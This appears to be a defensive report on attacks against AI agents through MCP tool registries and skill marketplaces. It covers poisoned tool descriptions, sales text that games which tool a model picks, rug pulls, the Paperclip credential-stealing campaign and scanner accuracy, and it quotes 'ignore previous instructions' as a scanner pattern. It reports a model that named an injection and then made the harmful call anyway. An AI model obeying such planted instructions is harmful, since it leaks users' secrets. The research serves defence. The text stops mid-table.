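The most effective attacks, which succeeded 46.7% of the time, changed one detail of something the user had asked for, such as the recipient of an email. Attack text from an older benchmark, written for the results that tools return, almost never worked when the researchers moved it into a tool's description. They think it failed because it didn't connect its instruction to the user's task. If so, a hostile description works best when it resembles ordinary guidance on using a tool, which also makes it hard for a scanner to detect.

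The researchers also found that more capable models were often easier to exploit. Attacks on the smallest Qwen3 model they tested succeeded 14.0% of the time with its reasoning mode off and 41.8% with it on. They attributed this to better instruction-following.

### Results on models of 2026

More recent results don't support a general rule that better models are easier to poison. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli tested 18 models through the eleven frameworks and once without any framework. They used 45 attack scenarios and let the tools actually run. The agent could access a folder containing a planted secret, and a separate server recorded anything that reached the attacker's address.

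Attacks succeeded in 2,113 of the 9,215 runs that produced a verdict, or 22.9%. The differences between models were very large.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| GLM-5 | 24.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.1% |
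| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models did much better than its older ones, while Mistral Large 3 did worse than its predecessor. Shaikh and Montaruli think a provider's investment in safety training matters more than a model's size or age. A model may recognise an attack and still carry it out. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 described the text as a prompt injection (an attempt to slip it instructions) and then made the harmful call.

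In most of the successful runs, the evidence of success was a tool call aimed at the attacker. The planted secret verifiably arrived in only 255 runs, but that number understates the danger because many of the other calls went to dummy tools on the attacker's server that were built only to record the request.

Some of the low rates may make the models look safer than they are. The scenarios came from published attacks, which the models may have seen in training. Shaikh and Montaruli also didn't measure how often each model completed the same tasks without an attack, so a model that rarely managed to call a tool would look safe. DeepSeek-R1 followed 70.9% of the poisoned descriptions in MCPTox but only 3.6% in their test. The two tests used different wording, tools and definitions of success, and perhaps different versions of the model. A registry operator should therefore be wary of quoting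 any one of these rates as "the" risk.

Real attackers can also adapt their text to the model. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) describes ToolHijacker, an attack that treats the wording of a tool's documentation as an optimisation problem. A fixed set of 45 scenarios doesn't measure how well a model would resist such an attack.

A smaller study, *MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026), found a similar average. In 2,579 tests on four models in email, document and cryptocurrency tasks, poisoned tool metadata succeeded in 22.6% of the tests that used it. Instructions hidden in images succeeded more often, at 38.7%.

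The framework mattered much less than the model. In nine of Shaikh and Montaruli's twelve set-ups, attacks succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time. The rate was lower with Pydantic AI, at 16.6%, because it does not allow two tools to register with the same name, which blocked every scenario that copied a genuine tool's name. Other clients could easily adopt this rule. When Li and Gao gave Cursor two tools with the same name from different servers, it always ran the one listed first, even if the model had selected the other.

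Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all five. LangChain replied that its library should pass on descriptions exactly as it receives them. It has a point, since rewriting them could break legitimate tools. Microsoft replied that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted. This assumes that somebody has already decided to trust the server, which may not be true if the user found it in an open registry.

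### Descriptions written to win the model's choice

A publisher can also use the description field to attract traffic rather than steal passwords, because when several tools could do a job, the model chooses between them largely by their descriptions.

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gave models pairs of identical tools and edited the description of one. They swapped the order of each pair to cancel out any preference for the first tool. When they added one sentence praising the tool and urging the model to use it, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B each made more than seven times as many correct calls to the edited tool as to the unedited one. Combining several edits raised the ratio to more than eleven.

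Other edits worked only on some models. A claim that a well-known company had developed the tool helped with GPT-4.1 but made almost no difference with Qwen2.5-7B. The tests covered ten models, and every type of edit in the main comparison beat the original description on average.

The sentence with the sevenfold effect is 92 characters long, so it would fit in the official registry's 100-character description, though with hardly any room left to explain what the tool does. A limit this short therefore doesn't prevent this kind of manipulation.

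Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, tested whether praise without any factual claim makes a model more likely to pick a tool. The main experiments used two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. Combining four kinds of praise raised the share of trials in which the model picked the tool by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. A checkable fact, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, helped about as much as one superlative.

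Praise also led the models to choose tools that could not do the job. When a tool's numeric limit was too small for the task, nano picked the tool in 16% of trials without praise and 51% with praise. It never picked a tool that covered the wrong region or language, however much its description praised it. So praise seems to matter most when the model has to compare numbers.

The order of the list mattered even more. When the descriptions were identical, both models picked the first tool about 72 percentage points more often than the second. In an earlier exploratory test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second tool. A registry that returns search results in a fixed order therefore influences which tools agents choose, whether or not its operator intends it.

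Agent cards have the same weakness, since agents use them to decide which other agent should receive a task. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and Gemini Pro to choose an agent for 106 flight bookings. When one card's description was positive and the other's was negative, the models chose the positive one about 98% of the time, but no publisher would write such a negative description. When the two descriptions were similar in tone, the models still chose the more positive one 84% of the time.

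In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) searched 36.1 million internet domains for agent cards and found 310. Few agents are exposed to this problem through public cards so far. The paper lists ten ways to manipulate a card, including exaggerated claims, misleading skills and instructions to any program that checks it.

### How common poisoned descriptions are

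These experiments show what happens when a model reads a hostile description, but not how often that happens. Kraishan scanned the code of 14,353 servers from the official registry for tool poisoning in August 2026 and found no cases. If the scanner could recognise every openly poisoned description, finding none in a sample of this size would mean that at most about 0.027% of servers have one.

The scanner looked for attempts to override earlier instructions, orders to conceal something from the user, commands to read password files first, and emphatic tags like those in published attacks. It could not recognise disguised instructions or hostile rules phrased as ordinary guidance. Because it scanned source code, it could also miss descriptions that the operator of a remote server sends but that are not in any public repository.

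Kraishan recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories, so for most of them there were apparently no descriptions to check for poisoning. Counting only the repositories with definitions would raise the upper limit to roughly 0.09%, which is still very low and is good evidence that crude copies of the 2025 demonstrations are not widespread in the registry.

Li and Gao did find suspicious descriptions in 18 servers across four other catalogues. Their tool, MCPInspect, searched for variations on "ignore previous instructions" and for labels meant to get the model's attention. The 18 were roughly 0.06% of the about 31,000 listings from which it had extracted tools. Most were demonstrations, including a deliberately vulnerable server for teaching. Another five were apparently legitimate tools that directed the model to use a second tool, such as one that marked an email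 as handled. Li and Gao don't identify any of the 18 as a real attack.

Li and Gao counted teaching examples, while Kraishan's scan skipped test and demonstration folders. The two scanners also used different rules for flagging an instruction as suspicious. The gap between 18 and zero therefore doesn't mean that one catalogue is more dangerous than another.

Broader definitions would produce much higher counts. *AI Tool Poisoning* (2026), from the security company CrowdStrike, counts misleading usage examples and input formats that accept too much as poisoning, but gives no figures for how common any of this is. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of MCP threats, also counts wording that presents a tool as the preferred choice, which would include a good deal of ordinary marketing.

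Detectors can overcount poisoned tools even when the definition of poisoning is narrow. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that flagged 9 of 125 honest descriptions, mostly because they mentioned another tool by name. At that rate, it would flag about 5,000 of the 69,027 tool definitions that Kraishan collected, even if all of them were harmless. A claim that several per cent of tools are poisoned is therefore hard to judge without knowing what the scanner looked for and whether a person read the matches.

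The low counts are compatible with the high success rates in the laboratory, since an attack can work well and still be rare. Attackers may have little need for poisoned text at present, because someone who persuades a user to install a hostile local program can run code directly. Poisoned text is more useful to the operator of a remote server, whose code never runs on the user's machine, and these scans are least likely to have covered descriptions on remote servers.

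### What an operator can do

A tight limit on the length of tool descriptions would penalise the most careful authors and catch few attacks. Descriptions in Shi and colleagues' sample averaged 55 tokens (words or parts of words), but those with security guidance averaged 264. In Shaikh and Montaruli's test, a check for descriptions over 500 characters caught 2 of the 45 scenarios, and another check also caught both. Burying an instruction in a very long text worked in 24.2% of runs, close to the average for all attacks. A generous limit still makes sense because it keeps the text short enough for a person to review.

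Removing invisible characters, apart from the exceptions described earlier, ensures that the reviewer and the model read the same text. However, the evidence that these characters help attackers is weak. Instructions written in them failed in all 209 of Shaikh and Montaruli's runs.

**Storing tool definitions.** A registry could collect each server's tool list and store it with the server's record. For a remote server, the operator can connect and request the list, unless the server requires a login. For a package, the operator has to run the program in a sandbox to get the list. Hao and Tan propose an inventory that holds each tool's description and input format and marks risky inputs, such as recipients and web addresses. A reviewer could then see which tools an attacker might try to misuse through a hostile description.

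A server can recognise the registry's request and answer it with clean text, so the stored copy may differ from what users receive. The copy is most useful if the client compares it with the descriptions that arrive after installation and warns the user about any difference.

*Weighing the Envelope* mentions a more radical proposal, TRUSTDESC, which ignores the publisher's description and generates a new one from the tool's code. This would remove sales language as well as hidden instructions. But a registry can't do it for remote servers whose code it doesn't have, and comments in the code might mislead the program that writes the new description.

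Registries and clients should display the complete description of every tool, including the descriptions of its inputs. Some of the clients that Li and Gao examined list only the names of connected servers. Three of the four clients also hide the inputs and results of tool calls by default, so in the shadowing test users saw that an email had gone out but not who received it.

Users probably won't read all the descriptions. The servers in Shi and colleagues' sample had about 19 tools each, and the descriptions of the tools and their inputs totaled nearly 2,900 tokens per server, or around 2,000 words. A page could help by highlighting sentences that mention other tools, local files or keeping something from the user. Publishing the text also lets researchers and competitors check it, and they have more reason to read it than someone who just wants to use a tool.

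**What agents see in search results.** Wang recommends that registries list capabilities and limits in separate fields, hide sales text from the agent while it chooses a tool, and randomise the order of results. In trials where a numeric limit mattered, nano picked the capable tool 49% of the time when descriptions were ordinary prose with praise, and 88% of the time when they used separate fields without praise. Much of the gain came from removing the praise, since ordinary prose without it reached 84%.

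In Wang's exploratory tests, a "Sponsored" label reduced the advantage of sales language in four of five models, but a general warning in the model's instructions that some tools came from commercial partners had a clear effect on only one.

The official record has no fields for a tool's capabilities, so an aggregator would have to add them and check the values. It can start by omitting the publisher's free-form 4 KB block from the results it gives to agents, because that block has far more room for hidden instructions than the description does.

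## Tracking what changes after publication

An operator can check the tide server's record and every tool description and find nothing wrong, but a user who installs the server a month later may run something different. After the check, the publisher can change the record, the package or the remote server. A skill can also send the agent to a web page that the page's owner can edit at any time.

### What can change behind a fixed name

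A publisher changes a record's text by publishing a new version, and the Model Context Protocol requires a new version string each time. The old text stays in the registry unchanged, so anyone can compare the two. A client that always requests the latest version will switch to the new text without comparing it to the old.

The code that a package installs can change too. The record for a local server names an exact version, and npm does not let a publisher replace the files of a released version. But most packages depend on other people's libraries, which npm downloads during installation. A package may accept a range of versions for each library, so installing the same version of the package later can bring in different code. With container images, the owner can move a version tag such as `1.0.0` to another image.

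In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a tool's answers change while its version stays fixed. They recorded the answers of 59 tools from 16 published servers, then sent the same questions eleven times over eleven weeks without changing the servers' versions. Seven tools gave answers that differed by more than their normal variation. Three were weather tools whose content had legitimately changed. A tool that recommends AWS documentation drifted until, by day 55, its answers differed from the recorded ones by the maximum the measure allows. The other three changed after a reinstallation, because their software kit accepts two major versions of one library and the format of its error messages had changed. A tool's answers can therefore change while its version number stays the same, though none of these changes suggests malice.

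A remote server is even harder to pin to one version, because its operator can replace the program behind the address without telling the registry. Many remote servers also stop working. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that the working share of its sample fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks. The paper also compared servers' first and latest versions and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1%.

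Finally, a skill can include an instruction for the agent to read and follow a web page. The site's owner can change that page while the skill's files and listing stay the same.

Security researchers use the term "rug pull" for a deliberate, harmful change to a server after it has gained users' trust. *MCP-38* includes gradual rug pulls, in which no single change would alarm anyone. It reported in March 2026 that clients did not alert users when a tool's definition changed.

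### Kraishan's census of version changes

The best evidence on how often records change is Kraishan's census of the official registry, published in September 2026. It covered 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. For the 8,900 servers with more than one version, a program compared the description, packages and remote addresses in each version with those in the next, a total of 37,160 pairs.

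The program sorted changes by their effect. An additive change introduces something new and keeps the old, while a breaking change withdraws a package or an address. A silent change keeps every identifier the same but alters the meaning or the destination, for example by rewriting the description or moving the remote address to another host.

Of the 8,900 servers, 4,547 (51.1%) changed what they advertised at least once, and 40.6% made at least one silent change.

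| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Description rewritten | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Package added | 991 | 11.1% |
| Remote address added | 924 | 10.4% |
| Package removed | 840 | 9.4% |
| Remote address removed | 586 | 6.6% |
| Remote address moved to another host | 370 | 4.2% |
| Suggested launcher changed | 311 | 3.5% |
| Connection method changed | 84 | 0.9% |
| Package moved to another package registry | 13 | 0.1% |

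Silent changes are usually less serious than the term suggests. About nine in ten of the servers with a silent change had a rewritten description, and the program counted a corrected spelling mistake the same way as a new purpose. The percentages also leave out the 12,743 servers with only one version, since there was nothing to compare. Across the whole registry, 21% of servers changed what they advertised and 1.7% moved host.

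The host moves matter most for security, because they send the user's requests to a different machine. The 370 servers made 441 such moves, or about one in 84 version updates. One server had published 1,159 versions, so Kraishan repeated the count with at most 20 updates per server, and the share of servers that moved host barely changed.

Kraishan did not contact the servers or check who owned the hosts, and considers most of the moves routine migrations. That seems right, since small developers outgrow free hosting plans, buy domains or change suppliers. A hostile move would also need a dishonest publisher or a stolen account, because whoever publishes the new version has to pass the namespace check. But the registry records a migration and a takeover in the same way, and clients receive no notice of either through the protocol. A client that copied the old address into its settings keeps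 using the old host, so a move first reaches new users and clients that refresh their settings from the registry.

Kraishan also compared these changes with a scan of the servers' source code. Among the 6,699 servers with several versions and code to scan, those with a silent change had 2.96 times the odds of a serious finding. Odds are the number of cases with a finding divided by the number without. If 10 of every 100 servers without a silent change had a serious finding, about 25 of every 100 with a silent change would have one, so their risk would be about 2.5 times as high.

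This is a correlation. Kraishan scanned the code only once, so the census can't show whether a server became less safe after a change. Kraishan thinks the most likely explanation is that careless projects both rewrite their records often and make more security mistakes. Size may also contribute, because there is more for a scanner to detect in a large code base, and this comparison did not adjust for size. Most of the serious findings were programs that accept network connections without a login, which is usually a poor default rather than an attacker's work. A registry could reasonably use frequent silent changes to decide which code to review first, but not to label a publisher as dangerous.

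The census also found that, among servers that changed at all, the median time to the first change was zero days. Kraishan concludes that a typical user's review is out of date the same day, but this applies only to servers that change. Bharti, who followed the same registry for 89 days, found that three quarters of records never changed and that 11.9% of a given group changed within 30 days. The most active 5% of servers produced 61% of all changes. Servers changed most often in their first week, which is consistent with developers publishing, noticing a mistake and publishing again.

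### The page that AIR replaced

Neither study could detect changes on outside pages. In June 2026 the security firm AIR showed what such a change can do. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR wrote a skill called `brand-landingpage`, which offered to build a web page with Stitch, a Google design tool. AIR submitted it to a GitHub skill marketplace with about 36,000 stars. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, and AIR advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

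The skill sent the agent to a documentation site for all set-up instructions. The site's address contained the product's name but belonged to AIR. At first the address led to Google's real documentation, and every scanner AIR tried, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's, marked the skill as safe. After people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR.

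AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts, and that it could have taken full control of every one. Nobody has confirmed these claims, and *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the number to AIR. The firm had a commercial reason to make open marketplaces look dangerous, because it was launching a managed skill marketplace, which it promoted at the end of its report.

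Others could check the method, though. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, traced the submission and its review on GitHub and found the skill file still online in September. The file instructs the agent to treat the outside documentation as authoritative, install whatever is missing and spare the user the technical details. Hoppe points out that an honest author would write much the same for a new product. Only the address was wrong, and a reviewer had to know Google's real one to notice. The Hacker News also reports that the named scanners examine only the submitted files and that other researchers had already demonstrated the same gap.

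*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that AIR also scanned 142,836 published skills and found that 17,822, about one in eight, refer to at least one outside source of instructions that could change. Those skills have 6.7 million installations between them. These figures measure exposure rather than attacks, and many of the links presumably lead to legitimate documentation.

### Clean copies that turned hostile

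A real attack campaign in July 2026 used the skills' own files. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs it from the repository's history. On 2 July the attacker copied the full source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a GitHub organisation with a nearly identical name. By 5 July the copied skills were on skills.sh, still identical to the genuine ones, and one already showed 2,264 installs.

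On 11 July the attacker added the same set-up document in seven places. It contained instructions for agents to download and run a program that collected passwords, access tokens and private keys. The main skill files still described ordinary tasks and referred to the set-up document only for installation, so a reviewer who opened just the main file would have missed the change. The skills ranked eighth on the site's trending list that day.

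By 2 August, when the hosting companies removed them, the skills had more than 1.7 million installs combined. skills.sh counts installs rather than people, and Zenity Labs does not know how many victims there were. The skills had remained available for three weeks after they became malicious. The attacker also published two packages on PyPI in July, and defenders spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. This comparison slightly favors PyPI, because its packages contained the credential-stealing code themselves, while the skills contained only an instruction to fetch it.

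TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity Labs found hundreds of empty package names, apparently reserved for later attacks. An empty listing would pass almost any check at publication.

Pinning the installed copy would have helped only some users in the Paperclip case. Someone who installed a skill on 6 July and refused updates would have kept clean skill files, but someone who installed it on 12 July would have pinned the hostile version. In AIR's case the files never changed, so a pinned copy would still have led to the replaced page.

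### Controls and what they cost

Immutable versions give every other control a fixed record to compare against. They are less convenient for publishers, who have to release a new version to correct a single word. The official documentation suggests adding a suffix for such corrections, as in `1.0.0-1`. But under the usual ordering rules, `1.0.0-1` comes before `1.0.0`, so the registry won't mark the correction as the latest version. A developer who wants it marked as the latest has to publish `1.0.1`, even if her package is still at 1.0.0.

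A digest is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, so any change to the file produces a different digest. Pinning means fixing an installation to an exact version, digest or address. According to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types*, records for MCPB files, which bundle a server into one download, must include a digest. The registry doesn't check the digest and leaves that to clients. A record for a container image may give a digest instead of a movable tag. The official examples for npm, PyPI and NuGet give only a version number.

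A digest covers one file, not the libraries that the installer downloads alongside it. To pin those as well, a publisher needs a lock file that lists the exact version and digest of every library. But a security fix in a library then reaches users only after the publisher updates the lock file.

Skill tools have started to record digests too. The Skills CLI, the installer for skills.sh, stores a digest of each skill's folder and compares it with the current one when the user checks for updates. But according to a rival tool's documentation on pkg.go.dev, it doesn't store a commit identifier, which would specify an exact state of the repository. It can therefore detect a change but can't fetch the earlier version again. GitHub's *gh skill update* describes a stronger option, in which users can pin a skill so that the updater skips it and notifies them.

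Pinning can take little effort for a small organisation. *We pinned every AI skill we run to a hash* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes a script that takes digests of 60 skills, plugins and server packages and compares them daily in about six seconds. The script gave the right result in all ten cases of the firm's own test, including one in which nothing had changed. The firm waits 14 days before accepting a changed item, unless someone overrides the wait with a written reason. Other people may discover an attack in that time, but the wait also delays security fixes.

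**Signed provenance** is a signed statement of which repository and which automated job produced a package. It would expose a package that someone uploaded with a stolen password from a different machine. Publishers have to release through a supported build service, which is some work for a hobbyist. The statement also doesn't prove that the package was built from the repository's visible code. One of the Paperclip attacker's PyPI packages came from an automated job in a public repository with harmless-looking code, but the job published a file that the attacker had uploaded by hand. A signed record of that job would have been accurate, but a reader who trusted the visible code would still have been wrong about the package. Provenance helps most when the signed job also builds the package from the visible source.

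**Stored tool definitions.** A registry that stores each server's tool list, as the previous section recommended, can also detect when a tool's description or inputs change. *Dynamic Tool Discovery for MCP Plugins* (Levert, 2026) explains that each Microsoft 365 Copilot plugin used to carry a fixed copy of its server's tools. Whenever the server gained a tool or improved a description, the developer had to package, validate and publish the plugin again. In July 2026 Levert presented an alternative in which Copilot reads the current tools from the server while it runs. This saves developers that work, but a stranger's new tool description can then reach the model without a new release. A registry could keep the stored copy, accept small differences automatically and have a person review only the important ones.

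A tool's results can also change while its definition stays the same. Chen and colleagues' system checks for this by sending test questions and comparing the answers with a trusted recording. In a trial with an agent and deliberately altered tools, the check reduced the number of tasks that received wrong values from 15 of 16 to 9. The remaining errors came from two tools whose altered behaviour wasn't triggered by any of the test questions. The check also can't detect a tool that gives correct answers while copying the user's data elsewhere. A full check took up to 512 calls per tool, which is too many for every server in an open registry but may be practical for a bank with ten approved servers.

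**Machine-readable differences.** A registry that keeps every version can publish a list of changed fields with each new version, so clients don't have to find the changes themselves. Kraishan recommends this, and it would take little work. Operators can use the same list to repeat their own checks. Bharti counted about 39 changed descriptions a day in July 2026, when the registry had 19,000 servers. At the same rate per server, the registry would have had about 100 a day in October, when it had 49,562 servers.

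Bharti also tested rechecking only the 5% of servers that had changed most often before. This would have caught only about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions changed next, and none of the newly added servers, which accounted for roughly half of all description changes. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its digest changes and periodically sweeping the whole registry. A weekly sweep meant about 2,700 checks a day in July and would mean about 7,100 at the registry's October size.

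The check must read current data. Of the 18,543 results Bharti's own scanner was displaying, 747 referred to descriptions that publishers had since replaced. In 379 of those cases, the description was already out of date when it was checked, because the scanner was using an old copy of the registry. The scanner now rejects copies more than 24 hours old.

Kraishan proposes that a client ask for the user's consent again when a server's remote address moves to another host. These prompts interrupt users, and people who see too many learn to approve them unread, but host moves are rare enough for this to work. The census counted 441 host moves and 4,909 description changes, so asking about every rewritten description would produce about eleven times as many prompts, most of them about wording.

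**Limits on outside instructions.** A skill registry could require authors to include all set-up instructions in the skill's own files. Links for background reading could stay, but the agent would not follow instructions on the linked pages. This would have stopped AIR's skill, but copied documentation goes out of date, and by AIR's count one skill in eight would need a review or changes. A milder rule would have the registry list every outside domain on the skill's page and store a digest of each linked page, though a server can show the registry one page and the agent another. The client can enforce a limit more dependably, by refusing to run anything it downloaded on the instructions of an outside page until the user agrees.

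By late 2026, registries had adopted the controls that need the least judgement.

| Control | Adoption by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Immutable versions | In the official MCP Registry, for the record's text |
| File digests | Required there for MCPB files, optional for container images; folder digests in the tools for skills.sh and GitHub |
| Signed provenance | Largely absent from the MCP ecosystem, according to Kraishan |
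| Stored tool definitions | No field for them in the official registry; fixed copies in some Microsoft 365 Copilot plugins |
| Machine-readable differences | Proposed by Kraishan, not part of the official registry in the September census |
| Renewed consent after a host change | Proposed by Kraishan; the protocol gives clients no notice of the change |
| Limits on outside instructions | A warning in Anthropic's documentation; the scanners AIR tested did not follow links |

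### Two versions of the tide server

Suppose that the developer of the tide server also offers it at a remote address, to which clients send the user's API key. She publishes version 1.1.0, and the registry produces this list of differences, with the old lines marked by a minus sign and the new ones by a plus:

```diff
- "description": "Tide times and heights for ports around the North Sea"
+ "description": "Tide times, heights and currents for North Sea ports"

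- packages: npm, harbourlight-tides, 1.0.0
+ packages: npm, harbourlight-tides, 1.1.0

- remotes: https://tides.example.com/mcp
+ remotes: https://tides.example.net/mcp
```

A workable rule is to assign each kind of change one of three treatments. When several changes occur together, the client applies the strictest of their treatments.

| Treatment | Changes |
|---|---|
| Silent update | A reworded title or description, a new icon, a new website link |
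| Notice | A new version of the same package, a new path on the same host, a reworded tool description |
| Renewed consent | A different host, package or launcher; changed start-up arguments; a request for another secret; a new tool that can send or alter data |

If only the description had changed, the update would go through without notifying users, though the registry would still repeat its automatic checks on the text. The package update requires a notice to users. It could contain hostile code, but users couldn't judge that from a consent dialog, so scanning and a waiting period are more useful. The new address ends in `.net` instead of `.com`, so it is a different host, and users of the remote server have to consent again. Users who run only the local package never contact that host and need only the notice.

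The dialog should show both hosts in full and state that the new one would receive the user's API key. Until the user answers, the client keeps the old address and sends nothing to the new one. If the developer has already shut down the old machine, the server won't work until the user answers. She can avoid this by running both machines for a few weeks.

The registry could spare honest publishers some of these questions by asking for a file on the old host that names the new one. Someone who had stolen only a publisher's GitHub account could not put it there. If the file is present, showing users a notice instead of the full dialog might be enough, unless the old domain had recently expired and changed hands. Publishers whose old host is already offline can't supply the file, so their users would see the full dialog.

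The rule works only when someone publishes a new version. If the program at `tides.example.com` changes while the record stays the same, the registry shows no change. The client has to compare the tool list with its stored copy each time it connects, and apply the same three treatments to whatever has changed.

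## Reviewing, scanning and ranking listings

A list of differences shows an operator that a listing has changed, but not whether the new version is safe. Operators face the same question with every new submission. They can choose from several kinds of review, and one kind may easily catch an attack that another misses.

### What each kind of review can detect

| Kind of review | What it can detect | What it tends to miss |
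|---|---|---|
| Schema check | Missing fields and malformed values | Anything harmful in a well-formed record |
| Malware signatures | Program files that resemble known malware | New malware, and harmful instructions in plain text |
| Pattern scanner | Wording or code that often appears in attacks | Unusual phrasing, and whether a match has an honest purpose |
| Language-model review | Instructions that do not fit the stated purpose | Compiled programs, and text written to mislead the model |
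| Running it in isolation | What the software does during the test | Anything that happens later or only on another kind of machine |
| Human approval | An implausible story or a wrong address | Whatever the reviewer has no time to open |

The best-known signature service is VirusTotal. It runs each file through about 70 antivirus engines, which look mainly for known malware and files with a bad reputation (Koc, Rivera et al., *ClawHub Security Signals*, 2026).

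Pattern scanners look for signs such as a command that downloads a file and runs it, but harmless skills can contain these commands too. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) ran YARA, a pattern-matching tool, on 60 harmless skills and 80 malicious ones. It raised an average of 106 alerts per harmless skill and 60 per malicious skill, so a long list of alerts is poor evidence that a skill is dangerous.

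For their own system, they also had an AI agent work through each skill in a sandbox for up to five minutes while they recorded its commands, file changes and network traffic. The agent skipped dangerous steps and noted what it had skipped, so the test could produce evidence of a theft without anything being stolen. They warn that one run doesn't cover everything a skill can do. Their sandbox also ran Linux, where a program written for Windows would normally do nothing.

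A person can notice that a documentation address isn't really Google's, but attackers also write with reviewers in mind. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) describes this tactic, drawing on an analysis of 35,878 skills.

### How registries review listings

| Registry | Review | What visitors see |
|---|---|---|
| Official MCP Registry | Namespace, package label and format checks; removal by hand | Status and dates, but no scan result |
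| ClawHub | Three scanners and a verdict from a language model | The verdict, its reasons and each scanner's result |
| skills.sh | No submission step; three outside auditors scan listed skills | A result from each auditor |
| SkillsDirectory | Moderators and more than 50 scanning rules | The scan result |
| GitHub's registry | Staff choose the servers | Servers sorted by stars and activity, as described at launch |
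| Stacklok's registry | Automated checks and manual review against published criteria | A "Verified" or "Experimental/Community" tier |

ClawHub has the most layers of review. Koc and colleagues, who work for ClawHub's operator and NVIDIA, say it uses three scanners: a pattern scanner, VirusTotal and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which focuses on what a skill instructs the agent to do. A language-model reviewer called ClawScan then uses their results and information about the publisher to rate the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. On 31 May 2026, it rated 25,504 of 67,453 skills suspicious and 206 malicious.

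ClawHub's audit page for a skill called `mcp-registry` says the skill "appears safe for searching registry data" and that ClawScan does not execute skills. The page was already public while the VirusTotal result for that version was still pending.

The maintainers of the official MCP Registry leave scanning to others. They are considering AI-based spam detection and stricter limits on how fast people can submit, according to the registry's documentation, but neither would look for malicious code.

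GitHub's registry began with a hand-picked list. GitHub said in its launch announcement that servers published to the open registry would later appear in its own automatically. Developers still have to email a request.

Stacklok, a company that sells software for running MCP servers, publishes the most explicit rules. Its *Registry criteria* classifies attributes as required, expected, recommended or bonus. A project loses many points for lacking a required attribute and none for lacking a bonus one. The criteria also set minimum numbers of stars and maintainers and accept only certain open-source licences.

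*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the scanners on three skill registries marked 46.8% of skills as suspicious on ClawHub, 23% on skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. The skills differ somewhat between registries, but hardly enough to explain an eightfold gap.

### How accurate the scanners are

A useful scanner has a high detection rate (the share of malicious listings it flags) and a low false-alarm rate (the share of harmless listings it flags). Two tests from 2026 suggest that existing products don't achieve both.

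Truong-Le and colleagues published theirs in November. In August, *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had combined 13 public collections into a set of 9,740 skills, then tested detectors on 839 malicious and 545 harmless skills from collections kept out of training.

| Scanner | Test | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Skill Scanner | November | 91% | 55% |
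| Cisco, with a small language model | November | 85% | 67% |
| YARA | November | 91% | 82% |
| Microsoft OSS-Detect-Backdoor | November | 33% | 28% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues' own system | November | 85% | 8% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | August | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| SkillFortify | August | 25% | 50% |
| SkillSpector, without its language model | August | 0% | 0.6% |
| Text classifier trained for the test | August | 96% | 62% |

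Depending on the test, Cisco's scanner appears either to raise too many false alarms or to miss nearly all malicious skills. Much of the difference probably comes from the settings. In the November test, a single alert was enough to count a skill as malicious, and the scanner examined the whole skill. In the August test, only an alert rated high or critical counted, and the scanner received just the main instruction text. A vendor's accuracy figure means little without the alert threshold and the input, so an operator should measure the rates of false alarms and misses again with the settings it will use.

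Testing a classifier on skills from the same collections as its training data can also make it look more accurate than it is. The classifier flagged only 9% of harmless skills from those collections, but 62% of harmless skills from new ones. It had apparently learned what skills from the original collections look like and treated unfamiliar writing as malicious.

Running the software seems to help more than reading it. When Truong-Le and colleagues gave their language model only a skill's content, it caught 54 of the 80 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 21 of the 60 harmless ones. When they added records of the skill running in a sandbox, it caught 63 and wrongly flagged five. Adding pattern-scanner results raised the number caught to 68 with no more false alarms. With pattern results but no sandbox records, the model caught only 28.

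This is the most promising result of the group, but it rests on only 60 harmless skills. Five false alarms out of 60 is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 18%. The system also used a much larger language model than the Cisco configuration did, so comparing the two doesn't show how much the design contributed. The system was also slow. Its language-model stage took longest when it had only a skill's content to work from, at a median of 320 seconds per skill. At that pace, checking 20,000 skills one after another would take about 74 days. Sandbox records shortened this stage, but collecting them could add up to five minutes per skill.

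Xiong and Zhang checked the scanners used by ClawHub, a live registry. Two people with software-security experience judged whether each of 180 skills had a concern that deserved human review, which is a broader test than whether the skill is malicious. They judged the skills without seeing the scanner results, then settled their disagreements.

| ClawHub scanner | Share of concerning skills flagged | Share of other skills flagged |
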